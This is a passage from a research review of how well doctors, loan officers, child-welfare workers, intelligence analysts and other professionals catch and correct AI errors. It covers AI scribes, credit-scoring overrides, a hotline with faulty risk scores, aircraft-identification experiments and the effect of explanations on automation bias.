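The figure depends even more on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Human review did little to narrow this range. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, but both also accepted every sampled error that the AI reviewers had rejected. The AI reviewers' standard for counting something as an error may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when they are shown an alleged error.

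The count covers errors that reach the signing doctor, and Fox and colleagues state that they did not measure how many the doctor catches. The best available evidence on this from British general practice is doctors' own reports. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe.

Of those users, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors' implications as significant to critical. Only 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% said they corrected one in ten or fewer. If that last group's scribes made errors as often as the ones Fox and colleagues tested, those doctors would be correcting at most about a third of the flawed notes.

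A survey can't measure what share of errors doctors catch, because doctors can only report the errors they notice. A doctor who checks carelessly will report few errors and may conclude that the product is accurate. In the survey, 55% of users rated the notes as better than standard documentation. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, and when the patient's first language was not English. Doctors may also find it hardest to remember exactly who said what in those consultations.

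### An invented splint in Seoul

One study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), followed specific errors from the AI draft into the finished note. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases at a hospital in Seoul. They first wrote all the notes by hand, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

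One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the least experienced did not. This 83% catch rate is based on a single error. The physicians had written about the same patient earlier that day, which probably made the error easier to notice.

The drafts also had six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the handwritten notes for the same items and found that 21 of 36 also lacked them, which they take as a sign that the items were unimportant. This is reasonable, though the other 15 notes included them. The comparison does not show whether physicians who started from a draft restored the missing items.

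Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

| Note | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.11 |
| AI draft before editing | 4.34 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| AI draft after editing | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts shorter and slightly lowered their ratings for completeness and correctness. The raters saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, so they may have come to recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first viewing, the drop in completeness and correctness was no longer significant, but there was still no sign that editing made the average draft more correct. The drafts contained few invented facts, so the physicians had little to gain from editing and some chance of removing or changing correct information.

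The edited notes stayed close to the AI's drafts. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1, they scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the same physician's handwritten note. One physician rewrote the drafts so heavily that their notes didn't fit this pattern. The others mostly kept the AI's text, much as the physicians in Essen kept most of the contour they started from. Working from a draft also cut the median writing time from 69.5 seconds to 32, which is the main reason a busy hospital would want the system. Physicians working at that speed have about half a minute to read the draft, check it against the record and make any changes.

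### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

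An unused draft isn't evidence that someone found an error in it. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. The dangerous errors are those in the drafts clinicians use, particularly if clinicians choose the ones that look good enough to send quickly.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, in which the AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

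Researchers often measure editing by how many characters clinicians change, but this doesn't show whether they removed the errors. A clinician can cut three paragraphs from a long reply and still leave a wrong dose in the fourth, even though correcting the dose might take only one keystroke.

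## Do loan officers and caseworkers override wrong risk scores?

Loan officers and child-protection workers often override risk scores, and in several field studies people working with a score did better than people or scores alone. How many wrong scores they catch is mostly unknown, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The clearest evidence of correction comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault displayed wrong scores and call workers followed them less often than correct ones.

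### What a lender never finds out

Lenders that use a credit-scoring model usually set a cutoff for the risk of default (failure to repay as agreed). An applicant with an estimated risk of 5% might be recommended for approval, and one with a risk of 20% for refusal. The estimate can also affect the size of the loan and the interest rate. The estimate may be wrong because the model is weak or because its inputs are wrong, as when software misreads a company's accounts.

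To judge an override, a lender needs to know whether the applicant repaid the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that lenders can observe repayment only on loans they grant.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | No override; lender sees the outcome | Override; lender never sees the outcome |
| AI recommends refusal | Override; lender sees the outcome | No override; lender never sees the outcome |

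A lender can check whether an override was right only if it turned a refusal into an approval. If an officer refuses 30 people whom the AI would have approved, nobody learns how many of them would have repaid.

Even the visible overrides are hard to interpret, because the lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 100 applicants, and an officer approves 20 of them, of whom 16 repay. The lender's records would be the same whether 40 or 80 of the 100 would have repaid. If 40 would have, the officer chose well, because 20 random picks would have included about eight good borrowers, and the catch rate is 40% (16 of 40 wrong refusals). If 80 would have, random picks would have done just as well as the officer, and the catch rate is 20% (16 of 80).

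The missing outcomes distort tests of the AI too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Lenders have already judged the approved applicants safe, so they are not a random sample. In the CommBank data used in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of loan applications but 19.7% of those that led to a loan.

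A lender could fill the gap by approving everyone for a while, but it would have to pay for the bad loans.

### Evaluators who saw the AI's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. Each evaluator made an independent decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu's summary of this research. The task had four versions, which varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

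The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The researchers counted both correct approvals and refusals, so they must have known or estimated how refused applicants would have behaved.

Showing the algorithm's rationale helped when evaluators had a lot of information, but reduced the benefit of working with the algorithm when they had little. One plausible reason is that evaluators with little information have nothing to check the rationale against.

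In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to be right, when its stated reasons seemed inconsistent with one another. Seeing the rationale made their overrides more selective without making them much more frequent. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the break-even formula would predict for an accurate algorithm with few errors to correct.

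The researchers varied the information on loan officers' screens. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that telling officers to be sceptical would help, although the article says that officers did better when "encouraged" to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

Lu also describes the results as fairer. Evaluators working with the algorithm wrongly refused fewer good applicants, without approving significantly more who went on to default. This benefits those applicants, but it is not the same as treating men and women, or rich and poor, more equally.

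A separate experiment by Lu and Zhang at an Asian microloan company, *1 + 1 > 2?*, did find a smaller gender gap. Evaluators saw either 12 facts about each applicant or about 70, including shopping habits, phone use and visits to places such as cinemas. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates with the larger set of facts: 10.6% when people decided alone, 5.2% when the AI did, and 3.1% when people worked with the AI and saw explanations of its decisions. People improved on the AI only when they had both the extra facts and the explanations. The AI alone relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and evaluators reduced the resulting bias by reconsidering.

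The default rate fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, but it counts only people who received a loan. A lender can also lower it by refusing more applicants, including some who would have repaid.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

At a company in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers assessed small businesses from 2016 to 2020, and an AI then made every loan decision until mid-2023. The company brought officers back to work with the AI after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. It was also seeking a wider range of customers.

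Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024 (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2026). The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and then makes the final decision.

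To measure what the officers added, the researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned:

deviation in profit (%) = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent

If a loan of 100,000 yuan earned 9,000 and the AI's terms would have earned 8,000, the deviation is +1%.

The average deviation was +0.21%, and officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. Officers also offered 27% more credit on average, at lower interest rates and for longer, so part of the gain comes from lending more. Chen and colleagues found that the deviation came mainly from differences in the loan amount.

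In 61% of these loans, the officer had overridden a recommendation to refuse. The sample contains only approved loans, so this figure is not an override rate. The profit measure also can't show whether those overrides were right. Chen and colleagues assume that, if the AI had refused a loan, the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate, but they still use the actual borrower's repayment record. A borrower who fails to repay therefore lowers the AI's estimated profit as well as the officer's, even though the AI would have refused the loan.

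Bad debts were rare in the sample, which limits this distortion. The company pursues late payers through their relatives and business associates and, if necessary, in court, so it usually recovers at least the sum it lent. But with so few losses, the researchers couldn't test whether officers made default more or less likely.

Privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about refused applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, because officers rarely refuse an applicant the AI has approved, so the missing cases are ones that both rejected. But some of those applicants would presumably have repaid, and rejecting them was an AI error that the officer failed to catch. Without those cases, nobody can calculate the share of AI errors that officers catch.

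The study is more informative about when officers help. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in particular circumstances, converted to a percentage of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
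| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer asks for information the AI has already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same home town | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers added more when they had learned something that was not in the AI's data, such as a son's willingness to help repay his father's loan, and less when they had a reason to be lenient. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022), an earlier study, found that loan officers use striking figures in an application as red flags to decide where to ask for more of this kind of information.

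When an officer asks for information the AI has already processed, Chen and colleagues interpret the request as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. This seems harsh, since looking at the original documents is how an officer would discover that the AI had misread them. The association also lost statistical significance when the researchers considered all the circumstances together.

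In July 2024, the company began to weigh the default rate of an officer's loans as heavily as the number of loans in performance reviews. Family support and business prospects then became more strongly associated with profit, and home-town ties became less harmful. But officers did worse than before both with borrowers who had other loans and at peak hours. The incentive to be accurate may have led them to use their own knowledge more, even where the AI's was better. The comparison includes no officers whose reviews stayed the same, so other changes during the year could also have contributed.

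### Measuring discretion without judging each override

An older experiment avoided the problem of missing outcomes by comparing whole portfolios. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit and use a machine-generated score and credit limit for each customer. The experiment randomly gave half of the companies a slider for adjusting the limits to reflect their own expertise and private information. Those companies' departures from the machine's limits then grew by 18% more than the other half's.

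Customers' payments and later credit scores improved more at companies with the slider. But the extra improvement came only from customers that were private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For other customers, extra discretion made no detectable difference, presumably because most of the useful information was already in the machine.

Where several lenders competed for the same customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future sales. An override that looks like a mistake when judged by credit risk can therefore be a deliberate business decision.

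Reviewers can also change a loan's interest rate instead of refusing it, so researchers can still see whether the borrower repays. *Second Opinions* examines LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human review. The reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes predicted defaults better than the AI's assessment alone. A higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, but the study concludes that the reviewers had mainly recognised risks the AI had missed.

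*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), however, found that an algorithm outperformed human underwriters on 140,000 car-loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to one or the other. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. The gap was largest for complex loans and those where the underwriters' interests conflicted most with the lender's. The experiment did not test overrides, but the result fits the Zhejiang officers' poor record with borrowers who had several loans.

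### Bankers with the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a model that advised customers of a large German savings bank on investing in personal loans, and gave bankers the final say over the advice. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but the study found no overall loss or gain in its average quality, so their good and bad changes must have roughly cancelled out.

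The researchers then gave customers money to invest. After making a first choice, each customer received either the AI's advice or the version that bankers had reviewed. Customers followed the reviewed advice more closely, especially on riskier investments, and were better off as a result. They followed it just as closely when the researchers described it as coming from a banker alone. A further online experiment suggests that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice without making them expect it to be more accurate.

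The extra trust helped customers here because the advice was good. If the model were bad, a banker's approval could just as easily persuade more customers to follow bad advice.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports that a child is being abused or neglected. Since August 2016, a model has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the child will enter care or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of entering care reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

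The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which left parts of a family's history out of the model's calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those given the label wrongly. They rejected the other 43% of wrong labels, even though they needed approval to do so. They also rejected many correct labels, so whether a label was correct made only a moderate difference to their decisions.

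They were more successful with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate cases that should have had a mandatory label whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made less difference, except at the top of the scale.

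This is strong evidence that professionals do not automatically follow a machine, but weaker evidence that the workers noticed the errors. Workers who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because the call and the family's records reflect the same risks as the correct score. However, workers did not ignore the tool altogether. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score qualified them for a mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

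The recalculated scores may also include information that nobody had at the time, such as a change in who the suspected abuser was. If investigations uncovered this information, some scores would look too low only because a worker had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had less effect on the scores than the fault did.

The agency's later decisions support the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases whose score was too low and in only 15% of the others. As with loans, there is no such result for the families that workers chose not to investigate.

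De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their access to other information. They heard the allegation and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the model had received a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The screen showed no reasons for the score. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

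The medical students in the prescribing experiment also had a reliable source, a built-in drug reference, but still made many errors. Consulting it took extra effort, whereas the call workers heard evidence against a wrong score in calls they had to listen to anyway.

A later trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), found that child-protection teams could do better with a similar tool without following it closely. The trial randomized which families' scores the teams could see. Children in families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so this measure avoids the problem of missing outcomes.

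The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They relied on statistical modelling for that comparison because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

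### Professionals and members of the public

Human judgement looks worse in online experiments, but most of the participants are not professionals. In experiments Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, members of the public made predictions about cases such as loan applications with an algorithm's help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the algorithm's advice made participants more accurate but that they still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

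These participants could not interview applicants or open family records. They had little information beyond what the algorithm had, so they had few good reasons to depart from its advice. Their results show how well untrained people use a prediction, not what a loan officer could learn in a 30-minute meeting.

The review *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, only some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When a model was given the additional information available to judges, it got better at predicting the better judges' decisions but worse at predicting the others'. The review presents this as tentative evidence that the better judges were picking out the useful signals in that information.

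## What is known about intelligence analysts checking AI output?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often working intelligence analysts correct wrong AI findings. The closest studies tested analysts on a related skill, or gave trainees, army cadets or members of the public a simplified version of the work. In the most informative comparison, cadets switched to wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of a similar age, and the reason is unclear.

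### Where AI enters and why its errors are hard to catch

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can examine. AI can label objects in satellite images, translate foreign reports, match faces, and search or summarise text. Analysts combine the results into an assessment for a commander or a government.

The US military's Maven Smart System uses image recognition to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. In the recent war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Smaller teams and faster delivery presumably leave fewer people and less time to check the system's output.

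Even with enough time, an analyst may have no way to check an AI's finding. A doctor who doubts a scan can order a biopsy, but an analyst often can't question the secret agent behind a report or get another satellite image of a convoy that has already left. Analysts may also learn late, or never, whether a finding was right. If a general moves troops because of a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the move may have deterred the enemy. Lenders similarly can't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

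Researchers can avoid this problem by using tasks with definite answers, such as judging whether a photograph is real, but these tasks leave out much of what makes intelligence analysis difficult.

### Working analysts and trainees

The largest of these studies of working analysts tested whether they could recognise AI-generated pictures, not whether they could correct AI advice. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, showed 32 US government analysts real photographs and AI-generated images. The analysts were right 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection the images came from.

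The analysts also mistook about a third of the real photographs for AI-generated ones, so an analyst looking for fakes may discard genuine evidence. Analysts with more than a year of digital forensics experience did no better than those with less.

Accuracy rose by nine percentage points after a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of AI images, such as waxy skin and objects that could not work. Most of the gain came from participants accepting more of the real photographs as real. Accuracy on portraits rose by about 40 points, with no clear change for other kinds of picture. The second test came straight after the lesson, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasts.

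A study of AI-written reports comes closer to analysts' everyday work, but only one person did the editing. In *SmartBook*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system that turns news articles into situation reports with links to its sources. An expert analyst edited the summaries until they were acceptable and removed less than 2.5% of the text. The analyst corrected a few factual errors but put most of the effort into adding evidence. The researchers do not report planting errors, so the small amount of deleted text could mean that the drafts were accurate or that the analyst missed errors.

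Gangi Reddy and colleagues also interviewed ten analysts about how they would work with AI. Eight said they would trust it for much the same reasons they would trust a human colleague, such as dependable information and clear reasoning. Six were content to review its work roughly as they would a junior colleague's. This approach may work less well with AI, because its mistakes come without the signs of inexperience that would alert a reviewer.

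The most realistic experiment took place at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which trains German officers. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers on an intelligence master's course 50 news articles about a 2017 poison-gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions and judge how likely various claims were. Fourteen had an AI that answered questions, summarised articles and labelled names and places, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

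The soldiers with AI scored an average of 18.2 points on the commander's questions, compared with 11.5 for those without it. They did better mainly on questions with short factual answers. The AI made no detectable difference on questions that required an argument.

Two of the 21 questions were traps. One asked which other nations had taken part in a US air strike, when none had. The AI search gave a wrong answer to both because it always found a passage that seemed to fit. The paper does not report how many soldiers repeated those answers. But the AI group outscored the group without AI on all but one question, so it must have done better on at least one of the traps, and some soldiers evidently did not accept the AI's answer there. This is weak evidence of careful checking, because the soldiers without AI may have scored badly by running out of time.

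Three soldiers planned to use the AI's labels to find relevant articles but abandoned them after noticing errors, such as people labelled as places.

Seven experienced military analysts supplied the answers used for scoring, taking nearly four hours each on average. Western governments still say that Syrian aircraft dropped the gas in the attack, while Syria, Russia and Iran say that ordinary bombs hit a rebel store of it. On disputed points like this, the scores measure agreement with other analysts, who could all be wrong.

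### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Two studies of aircraft identification measured more directly how people respond to wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was wrong about half the time.

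People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Half of the advice was right, so switching answers was not necessarily a mistake. Most respondents also had good reason to want help, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. Among people with low practice scores, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

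Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel on such a simple task, but their later study with Samotin gives reason to doubt this. In 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining why these figures differ from the first pair. The next table shows how often each group switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended. It covers only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

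| Rounds counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Civilians who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice and a right first answer, rough estimate | 11% | 35% |

The last row matters most for correction. Because there were only two possible answers, people could switch to a wrong one only if they had started with the right one. The estimate assumes that their first answers were right as often as during practice, 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians. The time limit and hidden parts probably made the cadets' first answers less accurate than during practice, which would make their true figure higher than 11%.

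On the same assumption, the cadets would have reached the right final answer in about 69% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the civilians in about 34%. Most of that gap would come from the cadets' better first answers rather than their resistance to the AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets harder to mislead. The cadets did know more about AI, scoring 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for the other differences. Scores from the five practice rounds didn't predict it either, although so few rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

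Other explanations are possible. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets all attended one American academy and took it three years later. People's willingness to accept an AI's advice may well have changed in between. The researchers argue that the gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, which is true but doesn't rule out this change.

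The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser did not help them, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, though in real work it would be sensible to trust a well-tested system more.

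The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure can't be used as a false-overturn rate because it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would be about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Civilians who were nearly guessing are unlikely to have knowingly rejected that much of it.

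### Matching faces

Face-matching tasks have definite correct answers and closely resemble some real security work. Software compares two photographs and reports whether they show the same person, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects the result. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) notes that few studies had measured how the software's answers affect reviewers, and that one of them found a worrying drop in reviewers' accuracy when the software was wrong.

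*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that a simulated face-recognition system made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the system alone. In one test, the system made errors only on the easiest pairs, which more than 89% of people judge correctly. Participants often failed to correct those errors and also overruled many of the system's correct answers.

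Most people would have known the right answer to these pairs without the system, so difficulty can't explain the missed corrections. This makes the result stronger evidence of automation bias than the Guangzhou pathologists' errors, because most of those pathologists had also been wrong without the AI.

People also overrule a system that is never wrong. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants saw the results of software that had judged every pair of faces correctly. Only 10% of the pairs showed two different people. Accepting all of the software's answers would have given a perfect score, but no participant achieved one. Participants also had little idea how well they were doing.

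The University of New South Wales in Australia (UNSW, 2015) describes face-matching tests of 27 forensic examiners from a professional group whose members include the FBI and police and border agencies. On the tests most like their daily work, the examiners made errors in 7% of cases and untrained students in about 15%, according to the trade publication Identity Week. One of the smaller tests used only pairs of faces that face-recognition software had got wrong. The tests measured the examiners' own skill, so they do not show whether an examiner would keep a right answer after seeing the software's wrong one.

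### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

Military accidents show how checking can fail in combat, but not how often it fails, because investigators study disasters and may never hear about errors that operators caught in time.

The Georgetown policy paper by Kahn and colleagues describes two cases in which US Patriot air-defence units misidentified friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic firing the default, and critics said the training relied too much on rote drills. But in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was set to require an operator's approval before firing, and the operator approved an attack on a misidentified target.

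In 1988, the AEGIS system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner that was climbing. The crew, who were already fighting Iranian vessels, mistakenly reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

The Georgetown paper suggests that the crew did not take in what AEGIS was showing, whereas the West Point study describes them as rejecting it. If the Georgetown account is right, the case illustrates misreading under stress more than distrust of the machine.

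People may also be too confident when an AI system appropriately reports low confidence. A US Defense Intelligence Agency experiment, described in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020), suggests that AI can give more cautious assessments than human analysts when data about enemy activity is scarce. An analyst who overrides a low-confidence rating in such a case may remove a warning that there is too little evidence.

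## Which interfaces and working procedures help experts catch errors?

Most interfaces and procedures tested so far help experts mainly by leading them to accept more of the AI's correct findings, and few clearly help them catch more of its errors. Other measures make people disagree with the AI more often, so they catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct findings.

The formula for the final error rate, *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, shows when extra disagreement is worthwhile. If a new procedure raises the catch rate by Δ*c* and the false-overturn rate by Δ*f*, it reduces the total number of errors only if

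Δ*c* / Δ*f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

When half of the AI's findings are wrong, a procedure reduces errors overall if it raises the catch rate by more than it raises the false-overturn rate. When 10% are wrong, it has to raise the catch rate by more than nine times as much. For example, a procedure that raised the catch rate from 50% to 60% would add errors overall if it also raised the false-overturn rate from 5% to 7%. Most experiments contain a far higher share of wrong findings than ordinary work does, so they make disagreeing with the AI look more useful than it would be in practice.

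### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation could help an expert by exposing bad reasoning. A heatmap, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

One large experiment found that clinicians rarely used heatmaps to catch an AI's errors. In the experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians saw an AI's rating for each of three diseases and judged why hospital patients were in respiratory failure. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For some patients, the researchers used models they had trained to be biased, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

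The 457 clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, but the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment suggests that some explanations mainly make people quicker to agree with AI advice. In 2022, each of 220 American physicians read eight chest X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong for two of them. Some saw boxes around the features that supported the AI's diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases and those with comparison images in 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The boxes halved the false-overturn rate,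 from 14.7% to 7.2%, with no detectable effect on the catch rate. They also made physicians agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong.

Showing experts a heatmap along with the AI's prediction sometimes adds almost nothing to their accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap.

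Language models can explain their answers in words, which might be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

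| What the radiologists saw | AI's accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how the figures varied with whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 above those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis.

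Part of the advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave one diagnosis. In cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. The groups also saw wrong advice on partly different cases. The catch rate may be lower than the 70% who didn't follow the wrong advice, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

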